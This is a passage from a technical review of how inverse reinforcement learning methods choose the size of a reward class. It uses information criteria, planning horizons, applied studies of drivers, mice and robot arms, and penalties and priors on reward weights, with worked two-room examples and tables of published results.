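The error can be large. One example is the earlier demonstrator in the two rooms, with weights of 1 on being in B, −0.5 on crossing and 0.5 on staying in A. The table shows both criteria for 1,000 decisions, calculated from the long-run log losses of 0.613 for the one-feature class and 0.561 for the other two.

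| Features | Identified directions | AIC, all weights | AIC, identified only | BIC, all weights | BIC, identified only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In B | 1 | 1,228 | 1,228 | 1,233 | 1,233 |
| In B, crossing | 2 | 1,125 | 1,125 | 1,135 | 1,135 |
| In B, crossing, staying in A | 2 | 1,127 | 1,125 | 1,142 | 1,135 |

Both criteria rightly reject the one-feature class. If k counts all the weights, Schwarz's criterion also favours two features over three by 6.9, or odds of 32 to 1. With 10,000 decisions, the odds would be 100 to 1. On the scale in *Bayes in the sky*, 12 to 1 is moderate evidence and 150 to 1 is strong. Yet the two classes allow exactly the same policies, so the data can't distinguish them, and with the correct count they tie. Only the three-feature class contains the demonstrator's reward.

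With independent standard normal priors on all the weights, the full evidence favours two features over three by only about 1.5 to 1, however many decisions are observed. This preference comes from the prior alone, because adding a third weight slightly widens the prior on the identified directions. The posterior for the weight on staying in A also stops narrowing, and settles at a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.65, while the true weight is 0.5.

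A tie in the evidence can also mean that the data measure an extra weight well but the weight improves the fit only a little. *Bayes in the sky* distinguishes the two cases by the effective number of parameters. With normal distributions, a direction with standard error s and prior standard deviation S counts as 1/(1 + s²/S²) of a parameter, so a well-measured direction counts as nearly 1 and an unidentified one as 0. If the evidence is equal and the larger class has more effective parameters, it recommends the smaller class. If the effective numbers are equal too, the data don't support any conclusion about the extra parameter. This is the case in the example, where each class has about two effective parameters.

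The measure also accounts for weights that are identified but poorly determined. With standard normal priors and 1,000 decisions from the coin-tossing demonstrator, the class with features "in B" and "crossing" has 2.0 effective parameters. Replacing "crossing" with the near-copy feature lowers the number to 1.5, although both classes have two identified directions by the rank test.

The correction to k is simple in a linear class because the unidentified directions are the same whatever the weights are. In other models, the correct parameter count depends on the distribution that generated the data. Drton and Plummer simulated data for a mixture of two normal distributions with three unknown parameters. When the data came from both distributions, the penalty for complexity grew with the sample size almost exactly as Schwarz's formula predicts for three parameters. When the data came from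 only one, the penalty grew only about half as fast, because many settings of the parameters then describe the same distribution.

Models in which a player switches between hidden intentions have this problem, and neural-network rewards can too, when different settings of the network give the same reward. Drton and Plummer propose a version of Schwarz's criterion that averages over the possible counts. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) gives another that holds even when no setting of the model is true. Both correct the penalty for complexity, but neither can distinguish between rewards that predict the same behaviour.

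Some methods choose among rewards that fit equally well by using a criterion other than fit. Amin and Singh describe a common heuristic that maximizes the gaps in value between the demonstrator's action and the alternatives, plus a term that encourages sparse rewards. Shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so it leaves those gaps unchanged. Only the sparsity term can separate rewards that differ by shaping, and it relies on the assumption that the demonstrator's reward is sparse.

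Selecting a class from data therefore limits estimation error, but it hides ambiguity without reducing it. In the example, any rule that breaks ties in favour of the smaller class selects "in B" and "crossing". That class passes the rank test, so its weights look well determined, but they are wrong, and more data only shrink their standard errors. Someone who needs the reward for transfer or interpretation should also run the rank test on the larger classes that tied with the selected one.

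### A shorter planning horizon as a smaller class

How closely a method can fit a set of demonstrations depends on how far ahead it assumes the demonstrator plans, as well as on the number of features. The discount factor usually sets this planning horizon. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a discount factor below the demonstrator's often gives a policy closer to the demonstrator's. They attribute this to a shorter horizon allowing fewer policies, which leaves less room for overfitting.

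Suppose the agent is perfectly optimal, crossing between the two rooms carries a penalty of 1, and the only unknown is the reward for each step in room B, which lies between −1 and 1. If γ is below 0.5, the future benefit of changing rooms can't outweigh the penalty, so the agent always stays put, whatever the reward for B. If γ is above 0.5, it can also be optimal to move to B and stay there, or to move to A and stay there. Raising γ above 0.5 therefore increases the number of policies the same reward class allows from one to three.

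Xu and colleagues prove more generally that raising γ never removes a policy from the set of policies that are optimal for some allowed reward. The set has one member at γ = 0, and as γ approaches 1 it can grow to at least |S| × (|A| − 1)^(|S| − 1), which is about 197,000 for 10 states and 4 actions. It has one member at γ = 0 only if all allowed rewards agree on the best immediate action in each state, as they do in the example, where staying always has the highest immediate reward. If the class lets any action have the highest immediate reward, every deterministic policy is already optimal for some reward at γ = 0, and shortening the horizon doesn't exclude any of them. A short horizon therefore reduces overfitting only in combination with some other restriction on the reward.

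They also bound how much reward the learned policy loses. One term of the bound comes from limited data and grows with γ and with the number of policies. The other comes from planning with the wrong horizon and shrinks to zero as γ approaches the demonstrator's value γ₀. This suggests that an intermediate γ is best, but the bound is far too loose to identify the best value. With γ₀ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, and at γ = 0.9 the second term alone is 90.

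The experiments are better evidence. Xu and colleagues used two grids with a few rewarding goal cells and two in which the reward depended on nearby objects, all with a true discount factor of 0.99. They ran two inverse reinforcement learning algorithms with different discount factors γ and counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert's. In all four tasks and at every amount of data, the γ that gave the fewest errors was below 0.99. With limited data, errors typically fell as γ increased, reached a minimum and then rose sharply.

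The best γ was high when demonstrations were very scarce, because looking further ahead helps infer the expert's actions in the many states it never visited. It fell at moderate amounts of data, where overfitting was the bigger problem, and then rose again as data increased. With dense data, one of the algorithms made few errors even at a low γ because it could copy the expert's action state by state, whereas the other was limited by a reward that was linear in a set of state features.

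To choose γ from the recordings alone, they drew 20 values at random, fitted a reward with each to 80 per cent of the recorded state-action pairs, and kept the value with the fewest errors on the rest. They split the data by pair rather than by trajectory, so a pair that occurred more than once could end up in both parts. Even so, the chosen γ led to almost as few errors as one chosen with knowledge of the expert's action in every state, and to clearly fewer than the true γ₀.

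A γ chosen this way is suited to imitation, but it doesn't estimate how far ahead the demonstrator looks, and the reward learned with it doesn't estimate the demonstrator's reward. Held-out likelihood can't distinguish between discount factors that fit equally well with different weights, as 0.5 and 0.9 did in the two rooms.

Planning depth can also vary from moment to moment. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fitted a single reward together with several policies that differ in how many future steps of reward they add up explicitly. They then fitted a component that sets the mixture of these policies in each state. In a simulated street-crossing task with 52 participants, the share of actions predicted correctly rose from 54.9 per cent with a standard method to 64.7 per cent. In a highway task with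 47 participants, it rose from 62.9 to 71.8 per cent. The tests used street maps and traffic scenarios left out of the training but the same participants, so the figures apply to new situations, not new people.

The learned reward was consistent with the one from the standard method, so most of the improvement probably came from the model of planning. A designer who blamed the standard method's errors on a small reward class might have added features to the class without fixing the model of planning. Kim and colleagues leave out the explicit shaping term that the standard method includes, but a reward that depends flexibly on state and action can still contain shaping.

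## How applied studies choose their features

Applied researchers rarely use formal model selection to choose features. In driving research, they usually pick the features from experience and fit the weights once. Researchers who study animals often give every location its own reward, so they have to choose how many reward functions the animal switches between.

### Expert judgement in driving research

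Wang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *HAD-Gen*, wanted to simulate traffic with cautious, normal and aggressive drivers. They sorted 10,080 vehicles from drone recordings of highways into these three styles and fitted a linear reward to each. They picked ten features by hand:

- for efficiency, speed
- for comfort, forward and sideways acceleration, forward jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), distance from the lane centre, and how fast that distance changes
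- for safety, the time gaps to the vehicles ahead and behind, and whether the lanes to the left and right are available.

They judged the rewards by the traffic that resulted. For example, when all vehicles followed the normal policy, 91 per cent reached their goal. None of their three research questions was about which features to use.

The study fitted ten weights to each group of drivers, but the aggressive group had only seven vehicles, compared with 7,776 in the normal group and 2,297 in the cautious one. With so little data, the likelihood may have no maximum. If some set of weights ranks every recorded trajectory above its simulated alternatives, scaling up those weights always makes the recordings more probable. The published weights are consistent with this, since their absolute values add up to 45 for aggressive drivers, 15 for normal drivers and 16 for cautious ones.

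Wang and colleagues read the large weight on sideways acceleration, 10.1 for aggressive drivers against 4.5 for normal ones, as a sign that aggressive drivers change lanes abruptly. But that weight is 22 per cent of the total for aggressive drivers and 29 per cent for normal ones, so the difference may only reflect the overall scale of the weights. The ten features also leave out collisions and driving off the road. Wang and colleagues give this omission as one reason why a policy trained with the learned reward, using only recordings, performed badly.

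Other traffic studies rely more on the designer's judgement. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) treats every feature as a cost with a non-negative weight, so the data determine how much a feature matters but not whether people like or dislike it. *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (2025) uses six weights, including a constant term, and keeps the reward linear because people find linear weights easy to interpret.

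Some researchers reuse a reward from their earlier work. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025) sets its reward by hand rather than inferring it from behaviour. Most of the terms come from the group's previous study, where they produced realistic road crossing. The new model lets pedestrians choose their walking direction, so it adds a reward for forward progress to stop them wandering sideways. The bonus for reaching the other side starts at 40, a value that gave reasonable behaviour in initial tests.

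### Two weights in a classic economic study

Economists call a closely related exercise structural estimation. They usually give the utility function few weights, because they want each one to have an economic meaning, such as a cost. The classic example, John Rust's *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), studies the maintenance manager of a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, who decided each month whether to replace a bus's engine. The main version of the reward has two unknown weights, one for the cost of a replacement and one for how fast operating costs rise with mileage. Rust fitted them to about 8,000 monthly decisions on 104 buses. He chose the features by economic reasoning, but he also tried several shapes for the operating cost, from a straight line to a cubic curve, and compared their likelihoods.

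### How many goals a mouse has

At least four teams have applied inverse reinforcement learning to the same recordings of mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes. Ten mice were thirsty and could get water at one of the end nodes. Another ten could drink freely beforehand and had no water port in the labyrinth.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, model the reward as a weighted sum of "goal maps". Each map has a value for each of the 127 nodes and a weight for each time step, so the weights can drift, for instance as the mouse becomes less thirsty. With trajectories of about 20 steps, two maps have about 290 parameters, which Ashwood and colleagues fitted to roughly 4,000 decisions.

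Ashwood and colleagues selected 200 similar trajectories from the thirsty mice, fitted the model to 160 of them, and chose the number of maps by the likelihood of the other 40. This held-out likelihood levelled off at two maps, one for water and one for home, and a third map only repeated the water map. For the other group of mice, with 207 trajectories, two maps scored best, one for home and one for exploring. In a simulation with two true maps, models with two and three maps scored equally well, so the likelihood alone would not have ruled out an unnecessary third map. Ashwood and colleagues also used the same held-out trajectories to compare their method with others, which makes it look somewhat better than it is.

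The reward depends only on the node, and the mouse can stay where it is. This satisfies Cao and colleagues' condition for state-only rewards, so behaviour determines the reward at each moment up to a constant. The two separate maps are less certain than their weighted sum, because mixing the maps and adjusting their weights to compensate leaves the reward at every moment unchanged.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) assumes instead that the mouse pursues one of several separate rewards at any moment. On the same 200 and 207 trajectories, the model with two rewards had the lowest Schwarz criterion (BIC) for both groups.

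Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, used much longer recordings of the thirsty mice, 238 trajectories of 500 steps each. They compared models with two to five rewards, and the model with three, for water, home and exploring, fitted best. They also varied how many of the mouse's recent nodes a reward could depend on. Using the current and previous nodes gave a better held-out likelihood than using the current node alone. Using three or four nodes improved it further but hardly changed the times at which the model switched between rewards, so they kept the version with two nodes.

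The best amount of history differed in their other dataset, 159 recordings of mice moving about an empty arena. The state was the type of movement, such as sniffing or grooming, and letting the reward depend on the previous movement lowered the held-out likelihood. Ke and colleagues suspect this happened because their preprocessing merged repeated movements, which made the time between states uneven. They used five rewards for these mice, the largest number they tried.

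In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, the fourth team, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), used a recurrent neural network to infer which reward was active at each step of the 238 long trajectories. Held-out log-likelihood averaged −0.87 with one reward, −0.65 with three, −0.59 with four and −0.52 with six. They chose three because the task had two obvious goals, with exploration as a third, they saw a plateau from four onwards, and Ke and colleagues had used three. But more than half of the gain from two rewards to six came from adding rewards beyond the third.

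The first two teams chose two goals for the thirsty mice, and the other two chose three. The first two used short, similar trips, which leave less to explain than 500 steps of unsorted behaviour, so the number of goals depends on the recordings and the model as well as the mouse. In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that mice hunting crickets switch between a small set of objectives, and checked the model on held-out actions.

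### Robot arms: three features or 65,536 rewards

In Bobu and colleagues' experiments with a robot arm carrying a cup, the designers chose three features by hand. Sheng and colleagues instead gave each combination of state and action its own reward when they studied BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings of people steering robot arms by remote control. They grouped the camera images into 2,048 states and the movements into 32 actions, which makes 65,536 rewards for each intention. They considered between 1,024 and 4,096 states and chose 2,048, where about three quarters of the states that a recording visits come up more than once.

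The held-out log-likelihood rose from −2.52 with one intention to −0.82 with six, with no sign of levelling off. Sheng and colleagues nevertheless reported results for four intentions, because the segments became too short to interpret with five or more. They named the four approach or depart, grasp, carry and idle.

The held-out score may be inflated, because the network that assigns each step to an intention takes the current action as an input, along with the state. If the score uses these assignments, as the equations suggest, the model is given the action it is supposed to predict. Suppose one intention favours left turns and another favours right turns. The network can assign every left turn to the first and every right turn to the second, which improves the score even if the mouse turns at random. More intentions allow a closer match to the actions, so such a score would favour models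 with more intentions, whatever the animal or robot operator was doing.

When every state and action has its own reward, shaping also leaves 127 numbers per intention undetermined in the labyrinth and 2,048 for the robots. The division into intentions depends only on the policies, so it isn't affected, but the individual rewards are unreliable as a description of what the mouse or operator wanted.

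### Pruning a large set of candidates

A designer can also start with far more features than the reward needs and let an algorithm discard most of them. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) builds features by joining simple ones with "and", and keeps those relevant to the demonstrated policy. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) learns the same kind of combinations with a Bayesian method. Both need a designer to supply the simple features.

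In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki use every state variable, its square, and every product of two different variables as candidate features, which gives m + m(m+1)/2 candidates for m variables. A policy that matches the expert's average for every candidate also matches the mean and covariance of the states the expert visits.

To choose among the candidates, they use the maximum-entropy model, in which the log probability of a trajectory equals its total reward plus a constant. A feature that contributes to the reward should therefore tend to have a higher or lower total on more probable trajectories. The method has four steps:

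1. Estimate how common each state is in the recordings, by placing a small bell curve around every recorded state and adding the curves up.
2. Add the log probabilities of the states in each trajectory to get a score for the trajectory.
3. Correlate each feature's total with this score across trajectories, and rank the features by the F-statistic, r²(n − 2)/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation and n the number of trajectories.
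4. Keep the features at the top of the ranking and fit their weights by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

This is fast because it doesn't require training a policy for every set of features. But it looks at one feature at a time, so it can keep two nearly identical features and miss features that are only useful together. It also treats common states as desirable, which they aren't always. In Acrobot, one of the test tasks, a two-link arm has to swing its tip above a line. The episode ends when it succeeds, so the expert spends nearly all its time in states it is trying to leave.

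Baimukashev and colleagues trained agents on known rewards to serve as the experts, which let them score each learned policy by the true reward. The table gives averages over 10 test runs. The candidate counts follow from the formula and each task's standard state variables.

| | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert trajectories | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Candidate features | 9 | 14 | 27 |
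| Score, all candidates | −221 | 115 | −132 |
| Score, selected features | −217 | 455 | −135 |
| Score, hand-picked features | −214 | 93 | −500 |
| Score, state variables only | −468 | 8 | −500 |
| Benchmark trained on the true reward | −157 | 500 | −74 |

The larger set did clearly worse only in CartPole, where the agent must balance a pole on a cart. In the other two tasks the scores were nearly equal, although the selected features produced a distribution of states closer to the expert's. The paper describes the selected set as much smaller but doesn't give its size.

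Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that noise or spurious correlations caused the failure in CartPole. Overfitting seems unlikely, because 14 weights are few for 200 trajectories, and Acrobot had more candidates and fewer trajectories without a similar failure. The candidates' inability to express a constant may have contributed, since the true reward in CartPole is 1 for every step until the pole falls and no combination of the 14 candidates equals a constant. In Acrobot, the state includes the sine and cosine of each angle, whose squares sum to 1, so the full set of candidates can express the true penalty of 1 per step.

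A constant term in the reward matters in both tasks because the agent can end the episode. The CartPole score of 8 with the state variables alone is about as low as possible, which suggests that the agent learned to drop the pole because its learned reward is negative at every step. The missing constant can't be the whole explanation, since the agent still scored 455 with the selected features, which also lack one.

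The later method, in *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024), adds products of three variables to the candidate features. It scores trajectories by how common each pair of consecutive states is, which partly accounts for the order of events. It also adds trajectories from a half-trained agent and gives them low scores, as examples of what the expert doesn't do. Each of the four tasks is to move a simulated robot forward, with 100 expert trajectories for Hopper and 150 for each of the others. The candidate counts below assume that every product of up to three variables is a candidate.

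| | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate features | 363 | 1,139 | 1,139 | 4,059 |
| Selected features | 10 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| State variables | 11 | 17 | 17 | 27 |
| Score, selected features | 2,110 | 5,514 | 3,108 | 2,236 |
| Score, state variables only | 1,222 | 4,923 | 1,157 | 1,681 |
| Score, hand-picked features | 975 | 4,991 | 1,233 | 1,095 |
| Score, expert | 2,901 | 6,806 | 4,242 | 1,970 |

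The selected features did best in every task, though the standard deviations for Ant are close to 1,000, too large for a firm ranking. The most useful comparison is with the state variables, because that reward class is only slightly larger than the selected one in all four tasks, so the selected features did better because of their quality rather than their smaller number.

The later paper has no baseline that uses all the candidate features, which its authors considered impractical, so it doesn't show whether the larger set would have done worse. It also doesn't test how many features to keep. It makes a good case, though, that a reward with few features is easier to use. The learned reward for HalfCheetah fits on three lines, and its largest terms favour forward speed. Doubling the weight on speed raised the average speed from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving it lowered the average to 0.09, although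 speeds varied a lot within each setting.

### Which habits have evidence behind them

Seven of these studies learn rewards by inverse reinforcement learning and report enough detail to compare how they settled on a size.

| Study | Size used | Demonstrations | Sizes compared | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 10 features | 7 to 7,776 vehicles per style | None | Expert judgement |
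| Ashwood and colleagues | 2 maps | 200 and 207 trajectories | 1 to 4 maps | Held-out likelihood |
| Zhu and colleagues | 2 rewards | 200 and 207 trajectories | Several numbers of rewards | Schwarz's criterion |
| Ke and colleagues | 3 and 5 rewards | 238 and 159 trajectories | 2 to 5 rewards | Held-out likelihood |
| Sheng and colleagues | 3 and 4 rewards | 238 mouse trajectories, plus robot recordings | 1 to 6 rewards | Ease of interpretation |
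| *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | A subset of 9 to 27 candidates | 100 to 200 trajectories | The subset and the full set | F-statistic |
| Baimukashev and colleagues | 10 to 20 features | 100 to 150 trajectories | None | F-statistic |

Five of the seven studies compared reward classes of different sizes, but four of those varied the number of rewards that a mouse or a robot operator switches between. Only one varied the number of features within a single reward, and it tried two sizes in each of three tasks. There is therefore very little evidence from applied work about the best number of features.

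The most tested practice is to add components until the fit stops improving. This worked for Ashwood and colleagues because the score levelled off and they could see that the third map was redundant. It can't determine how many components to use when the score keeps rising, as it did for Sheng and colleagues, who then relied on whether they could name the segments. That criterion is reasonable for a study that aims at interpretation, but it provides little evidence about whether the extra rewards are real.

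Automatically selected features outperformed hand-picked ones in six of the seven control tasks, and the two performed nearly equally in the seventh, Pendulum. However, the people proposing the automatic method picked the manual features themselves, and the tasks were simulated machines. A driving researcher who includes the time gap to the vehicle ahead can draw on a long record of studies of how people follow other cars. Driving studies rarely report how much worse the fit becomes without a given feature, although testing every feature in a ten-feature reward takes only ten more fits to the same recordings.

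Studies that reuse an earlier reward do so mostly out of custom. Reuse also makes studies easier to compare, which is partly why Sheng and colleagues chose three features. But a reward that worked in one model may not suit another. For example, when simulated pedestrians were allowed to walk in any direction, the old reward needed a new term to get them across the road.

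## Using a large class with a penalty or a prior

A designer can keep all the features and penalise rewards that rely on them heavily, instead of deciding which features to leave out. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues for this approach in machine learning generally, because a small class may exclude the truth, whereas a large class with a preference for simple solutions can still reach it if the data require it. To illustrate this, he fitted curves with a quadratic, a polynomial of order 15, and the same order-15 polynomial with a penalty on its coefficients that was larger for higher powers. On three problems of varying complexity, the penalised polynomial predicted at least as well as the other two at every amount of data.

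A reward class can use the same design. On a 128 by 128 grid, the designer could give each 16 by 16 block of cells a lightly penalized feature and each single cell a heavily penalized one. With few demonstrations, the learned reward would be nearly constant within each block, as in Abbeel and Ng's class. With many demonstrations, the cell weights could adjust the reward wherever the block features alone fit the data poorly.

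### From no penalty to a hard restriction

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) argue that expressive reward classes, such as neural networks, are crucial for explaining complex behaviour without hand-crafted features, but that they easily overfit a finite set of demonstrations. They therefore study the largest possible class, all rewards r(s,a), with a convex penalty ψ(r), and work out which policy results from learning a reward with this penalty and then optimising that reward.

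Let ρ_E(s,a) be the discounted number of times the demonstrator takes action a in state s, and ρ_π(s,a) the same for a policy π. With λ = 1, the learned policy is the one that minimises

max over r of { Σ r(s,a) × (ρ_E(s,a) − ρ_π(s,a)) − ψ(r) } − entropy of π.

The sum is how much more reward the demonstrator collects than the policy. The reward is chosen to make this difference large, and the policy is chosen to make it small. Since the problem is concave in the reward and convex in the frequencies, the order of the two steps doesn't matter.

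Without a penalty, the maximum is infinite if the frequencies differ anywhere, because the reward for a state-action pair that the demonstrator visits more often can grow without limit. The learned policy must therefore match the demonstrator's frequencies exactly. In practice these frequencies come from recordings. Most state-action pairs in a large environment never occur in the recordings, so a policy that matches them exactly never visits those pairs either. In the two rooms, a demonstrator who crosses from B 20 per cent of the time has about one chance in nine of never crossing in ten recorded decisions there. The inferred reward would then make staying infinitely better than crossing.

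A hard restriction to a class is a penalty equal to zero inside the class and infinite outside it. With this penalty, the maximum is the demonstrator's largest advantage over the policy under any reward in the class, and classic apprenticeship learning minimises this quantity. For Abbeel and Ng's class, where the squared weights sum to at most 1, it equals the straight-line distance between the demonstrator's and the policy's feature totals. For Syed and Schapire's class, where non-negative weights sum to 1, it is the policy's largest shortfall on any single feature.

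Other penalties lie between these extremes, such as ψ(r) = (c/2) Σ r(s,a)². The best reward for each state-action pair is then (ρ_E − ρ_π)/c, and the maximum is the sum of the squared differences in frequency, divided by 2c. This maximum rises only modestly when the policy takes actions that are missing from the recordings, and the entropy term encourages it to take them. As c increases, the policy moves further from the recorded frequencies and behaves more randomly.

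Ho and Ermon's own penalty allows any positive reward, but becomes very large if the reward for the demonstrator's recorded state-action pairs is close to zero. With this penalty, the maximum is, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is zero only when the policy and the demonstrator have identical state-action frequencies. To compute it, Ho and Ermon train a neural network to distinguish the policy's pairs from the demonstrator's, and use its output as the reward.

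They compared this method with the two linear classes on nine simulated control tasks. On three simple ones, such as balancing a pole, the linear classes mostly came close to the expert, though the neural reward did better. On the harder tasks, the neural reward did much better than the linear classes and almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. With a four-legged robot, both linear classes did worse than random actions. Behavioural cloning needed fewer demonstrations than the neural reward on one task, reaching for a target with an arm. On a simulated humanoid, it never got above 60 per cent of the expert's performance, while the neural reward matched the expert at every amount of data tested.

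These results support using a large class for imitation. They don't show how much of the success is due to the penalty, because the network, which had two hidden layers of 100 units, tends to give similar rewards to similar states whatever the penalty is. The rewards may also be useless after training. Ho and Ermon used no entropy bonus on eight of the nine tasks. Without it, once the policy matches the demonstrator perfectly, the network's optimal output is a probability of one half for every state-action pair, so the final reward is constant.

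### Which reward the penalty selects

When several rewards explain the behaviour equally well, a penalty breaks the tie. If the penalty stays fixed while the number of demonstrations grows, the learned reward approaches whichever of these rewards has the smallest penalty, which may not be the true reward.

For example, the three-feature class for the two rooms has features for being in B, crossing, and staying in A. Behaviour does not determine the weights along the direction (1.9, 0.9, 1.8). The table gives the weights that two common penalties select with unlimited data for each of three demonstrators.

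| True weights | Smallest sum of squares | Smallest sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −0.5, 0 | 0.64, −0.67, −0.34 | 1, −0.5, 0 |
| 1, −0.5, 0.5 | 0.42, −0.78, −0.05 | 0.47, −0.75, 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.42, 0.22, −0.55 | 0, 0.03, −0.95 |

Penalising the sum of squared weights spreads the reward over all three features and gives the wrong reward each time. Penalising the sum of the weights' absolute values favours weights of exactly zero, so it recovers the first demonstrator's reward. But the second demonstrator cares about all three features, and this penalty wrongly removes one of them.

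The third demonstrator's reward also has a zero weight, but the penalty still fails. Subtracting t times the unidentified direction from the true weights, for a small positive t, lowers the penalty by 1.9t for being in B and by 0.9t for crossing, and raises it by 1.8t for staying in A, a net decrease of t. The first demonstrator's weight on crossing is negative, so the same step raises the penalty on crossing, and the net change is an increase of 0.8t. A step in the opposite direction raises the penalty for both demonstrators. Knowing that the true reward is sparse is therefore not enough, because success also depends on how the features relate to the unidentified direction.

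The selected reward also depends on the units. Suppose the designer records 10 instead of 1 whenever the first demonstrator stays in A. A weight one tenth as large then has the same effect and incurs one tenth of the penalty. Minimising the sum of absolute values now selects weights of 0, −0.97 and −0.95 (in the old units), although the demonstrator and the behaviour are the same.

This is harmless in imitation, but it can matter in a new environment. If someone locks the door, the third demonstrator tries it 62 per cent of the time in both rooms. The weights of 0, 0.03 and −0.95 predict 73 per cent in room A and 51 per cent in room B.

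### Priors on the number of changes and features

A penalty can also express a belief about the structure of the reward. Shehab and colleagues use one this way for rewards that change over time, which are especially ambiguous. They note that there is no consensus on how to choose among rewards that explain the same behaviour.

One of their priors is that the reward changes rarely. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode, extending each interval for as long as a single constant reward can explain the behaviour in it, then starting a new one. Several rewards may tie for the smallest number of changes, and the algorithm returns one of them.

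They tested it on a 5 by 5 grid with five actions, episodes of 50 steps and a reward that changed five times. Given the exact policy, it found all five changes. When they estimated the policy from recorded trajectories, it found on average 1.1 changes with 200,000 trajectories, 3.5 with 1 million and all five with 8 million. It never found too many, because it allows for sampling error in the estimated policy, and when the margin of error is wide, one constant reward can fit steps that had several different true rewards. With limited data, its count is best read as a lower bound. This much data is impractical to collect from people or animals, but the task is also demanding, since the reward may depend on every state and action and the algorithm estimates a separate policy for each time step.

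The other prior is that a few features, unknown in advance, account for the reward at every time step. If the rewards at successive steps are the columns of a matrix, the number of features needed is the matrix's rank. Minimising the rank is hard, so Shehab and colleagues instead minimise the sum of the singular values, much as one minimises the sum of the weights' absolute values in place of the number of non-zero weights.

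In the test, the true reward had two features, one for a home cell and one for a water cell, with weights that drifted over time. The method found features that closely matched both after the experimenters aligned them with the true ones. Some alignment is necessary because different pairs of features can describe the same rewards. The experimenters then applied the learned reward to two new grids, one with barriers and one with cells that are hard to leave. The table gives the average log-likelihood of the true demonstrator's behaviour on these grids, with values closer to zero being better.

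| | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Reward with few features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Drifting goal maps (Ashwood and colleagues) | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| One reward for all times | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The reward with few features transferred almost perfectly. In the grid with barriers, the other two learned rewards predicted worse than the old policy did. But the comparison favoured the reward with few features, because the true reward had exactly the structure that the prior assumes and the learner received the exact policy. Ashwood and colleagues' method also had far fewer demonstrations, since it does not scale to as many.

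### Keeping the whole distribution

Fitting a reward with a penalty amounts to finding the most probable reward under a prior. Penalising the sum of squared weights corresponds to independent normal priors on the weights, and penalising the sum of their absolute values corresponds to priors with a sharper peak at zero. A fully Bayesian method keeps the whole posterior distribution instead of only its peak, so it shows how much ambiguity about the reward remains.

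For the second demonstrator in the table of penalties, standard normal priors and unlimited data give posterior means equal to the weights with the smallest sum of squares. The posterior standard deviations are 0.69, 0.33 and 0.65, and each true weight lies within one standard deviation of its mean. A reader who sees these standard deviations will know not to trust the means. But the spread comes entirely from the prior. Halving the prior's standard deviations would halve the posterior's too, without any new information about the demonstrator.

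A Gaussian process is a prior over functions, so it can serve as a prior over rewards. The designer chooses how strongly the rewards of two states resemble each other, usually based on how similar the states are. Wilson explains that a common version is equivalent to a weighted sum of infinitely many bell-shaped features, yet such models often do particularly well on small datasets because they favour smooth functions. The reward remains highly uncertain where there are no demonstrations. Favouring smoothness can break ties between rewards that differ by shaping, but that choice comes from the prior and not from the demonstrations.

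A prior that favours simple rewards can also change which reward class the evidence favours. Wilson criticises the textbook result that evidence favours a polynomial of intermediate order, arguing that it arises because the prior gives every coefficient the same spread. If the prior on higher-order coefficients is concentrated closer to zero, the evidence may favour an arbitrarily high order. A designer who finds that the evidence is lower for a large reward class should check whether a better prior on the extra weights would reverse the result.

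### Whether neural networks escape the trade-off

Neural networks often have more weights than data points and can still predict well. As the number of weights grows, their error on new data sometimes falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent.

Wilson shows that linear models do the same. Suppose there are n noisy measurements and d features. If d is below n, the model usually can't fit every measurement. If d equals n, exactly one set of weights does, and those weights are often huge because they have to fit the noise too. If d is above n, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly, and common training methods find the set whose squared weights have the smallest sum. Extra features let this solution fit the measurements just as well with smaller weights.

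The effect can be calculated for n measurements and d features that are independent standard normal variables. Noise with a variance of 1 adds d/(n − d − 1) to the expected squared error when d is less than n − 1, and n/(d − n − 1) when d is greater than n + 1. With 100 measurements, the added error is about 1 for 50 features, 10 for 90, 11 for 110, 1 for 200 and 0.1 for 1,000. However, when d is greater than n, the solution also misses an average of 1 − n/d of the true signal, or 90 per cent for 1,000 features. Whether extra features reduce the total error depends on how strong the signal is and how informative they are.

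The second descent depends on a preference for small weights, so it is not evidence that size is harmless in itself. The same preference selected 0.64, −0.67 and −0.34 in the two rooms, when the true values were 1, −0.5 and 0. It improves predictions by limiting the effect of noise, but it doesn't identify which of several equally good rewards is the demonstrator's.

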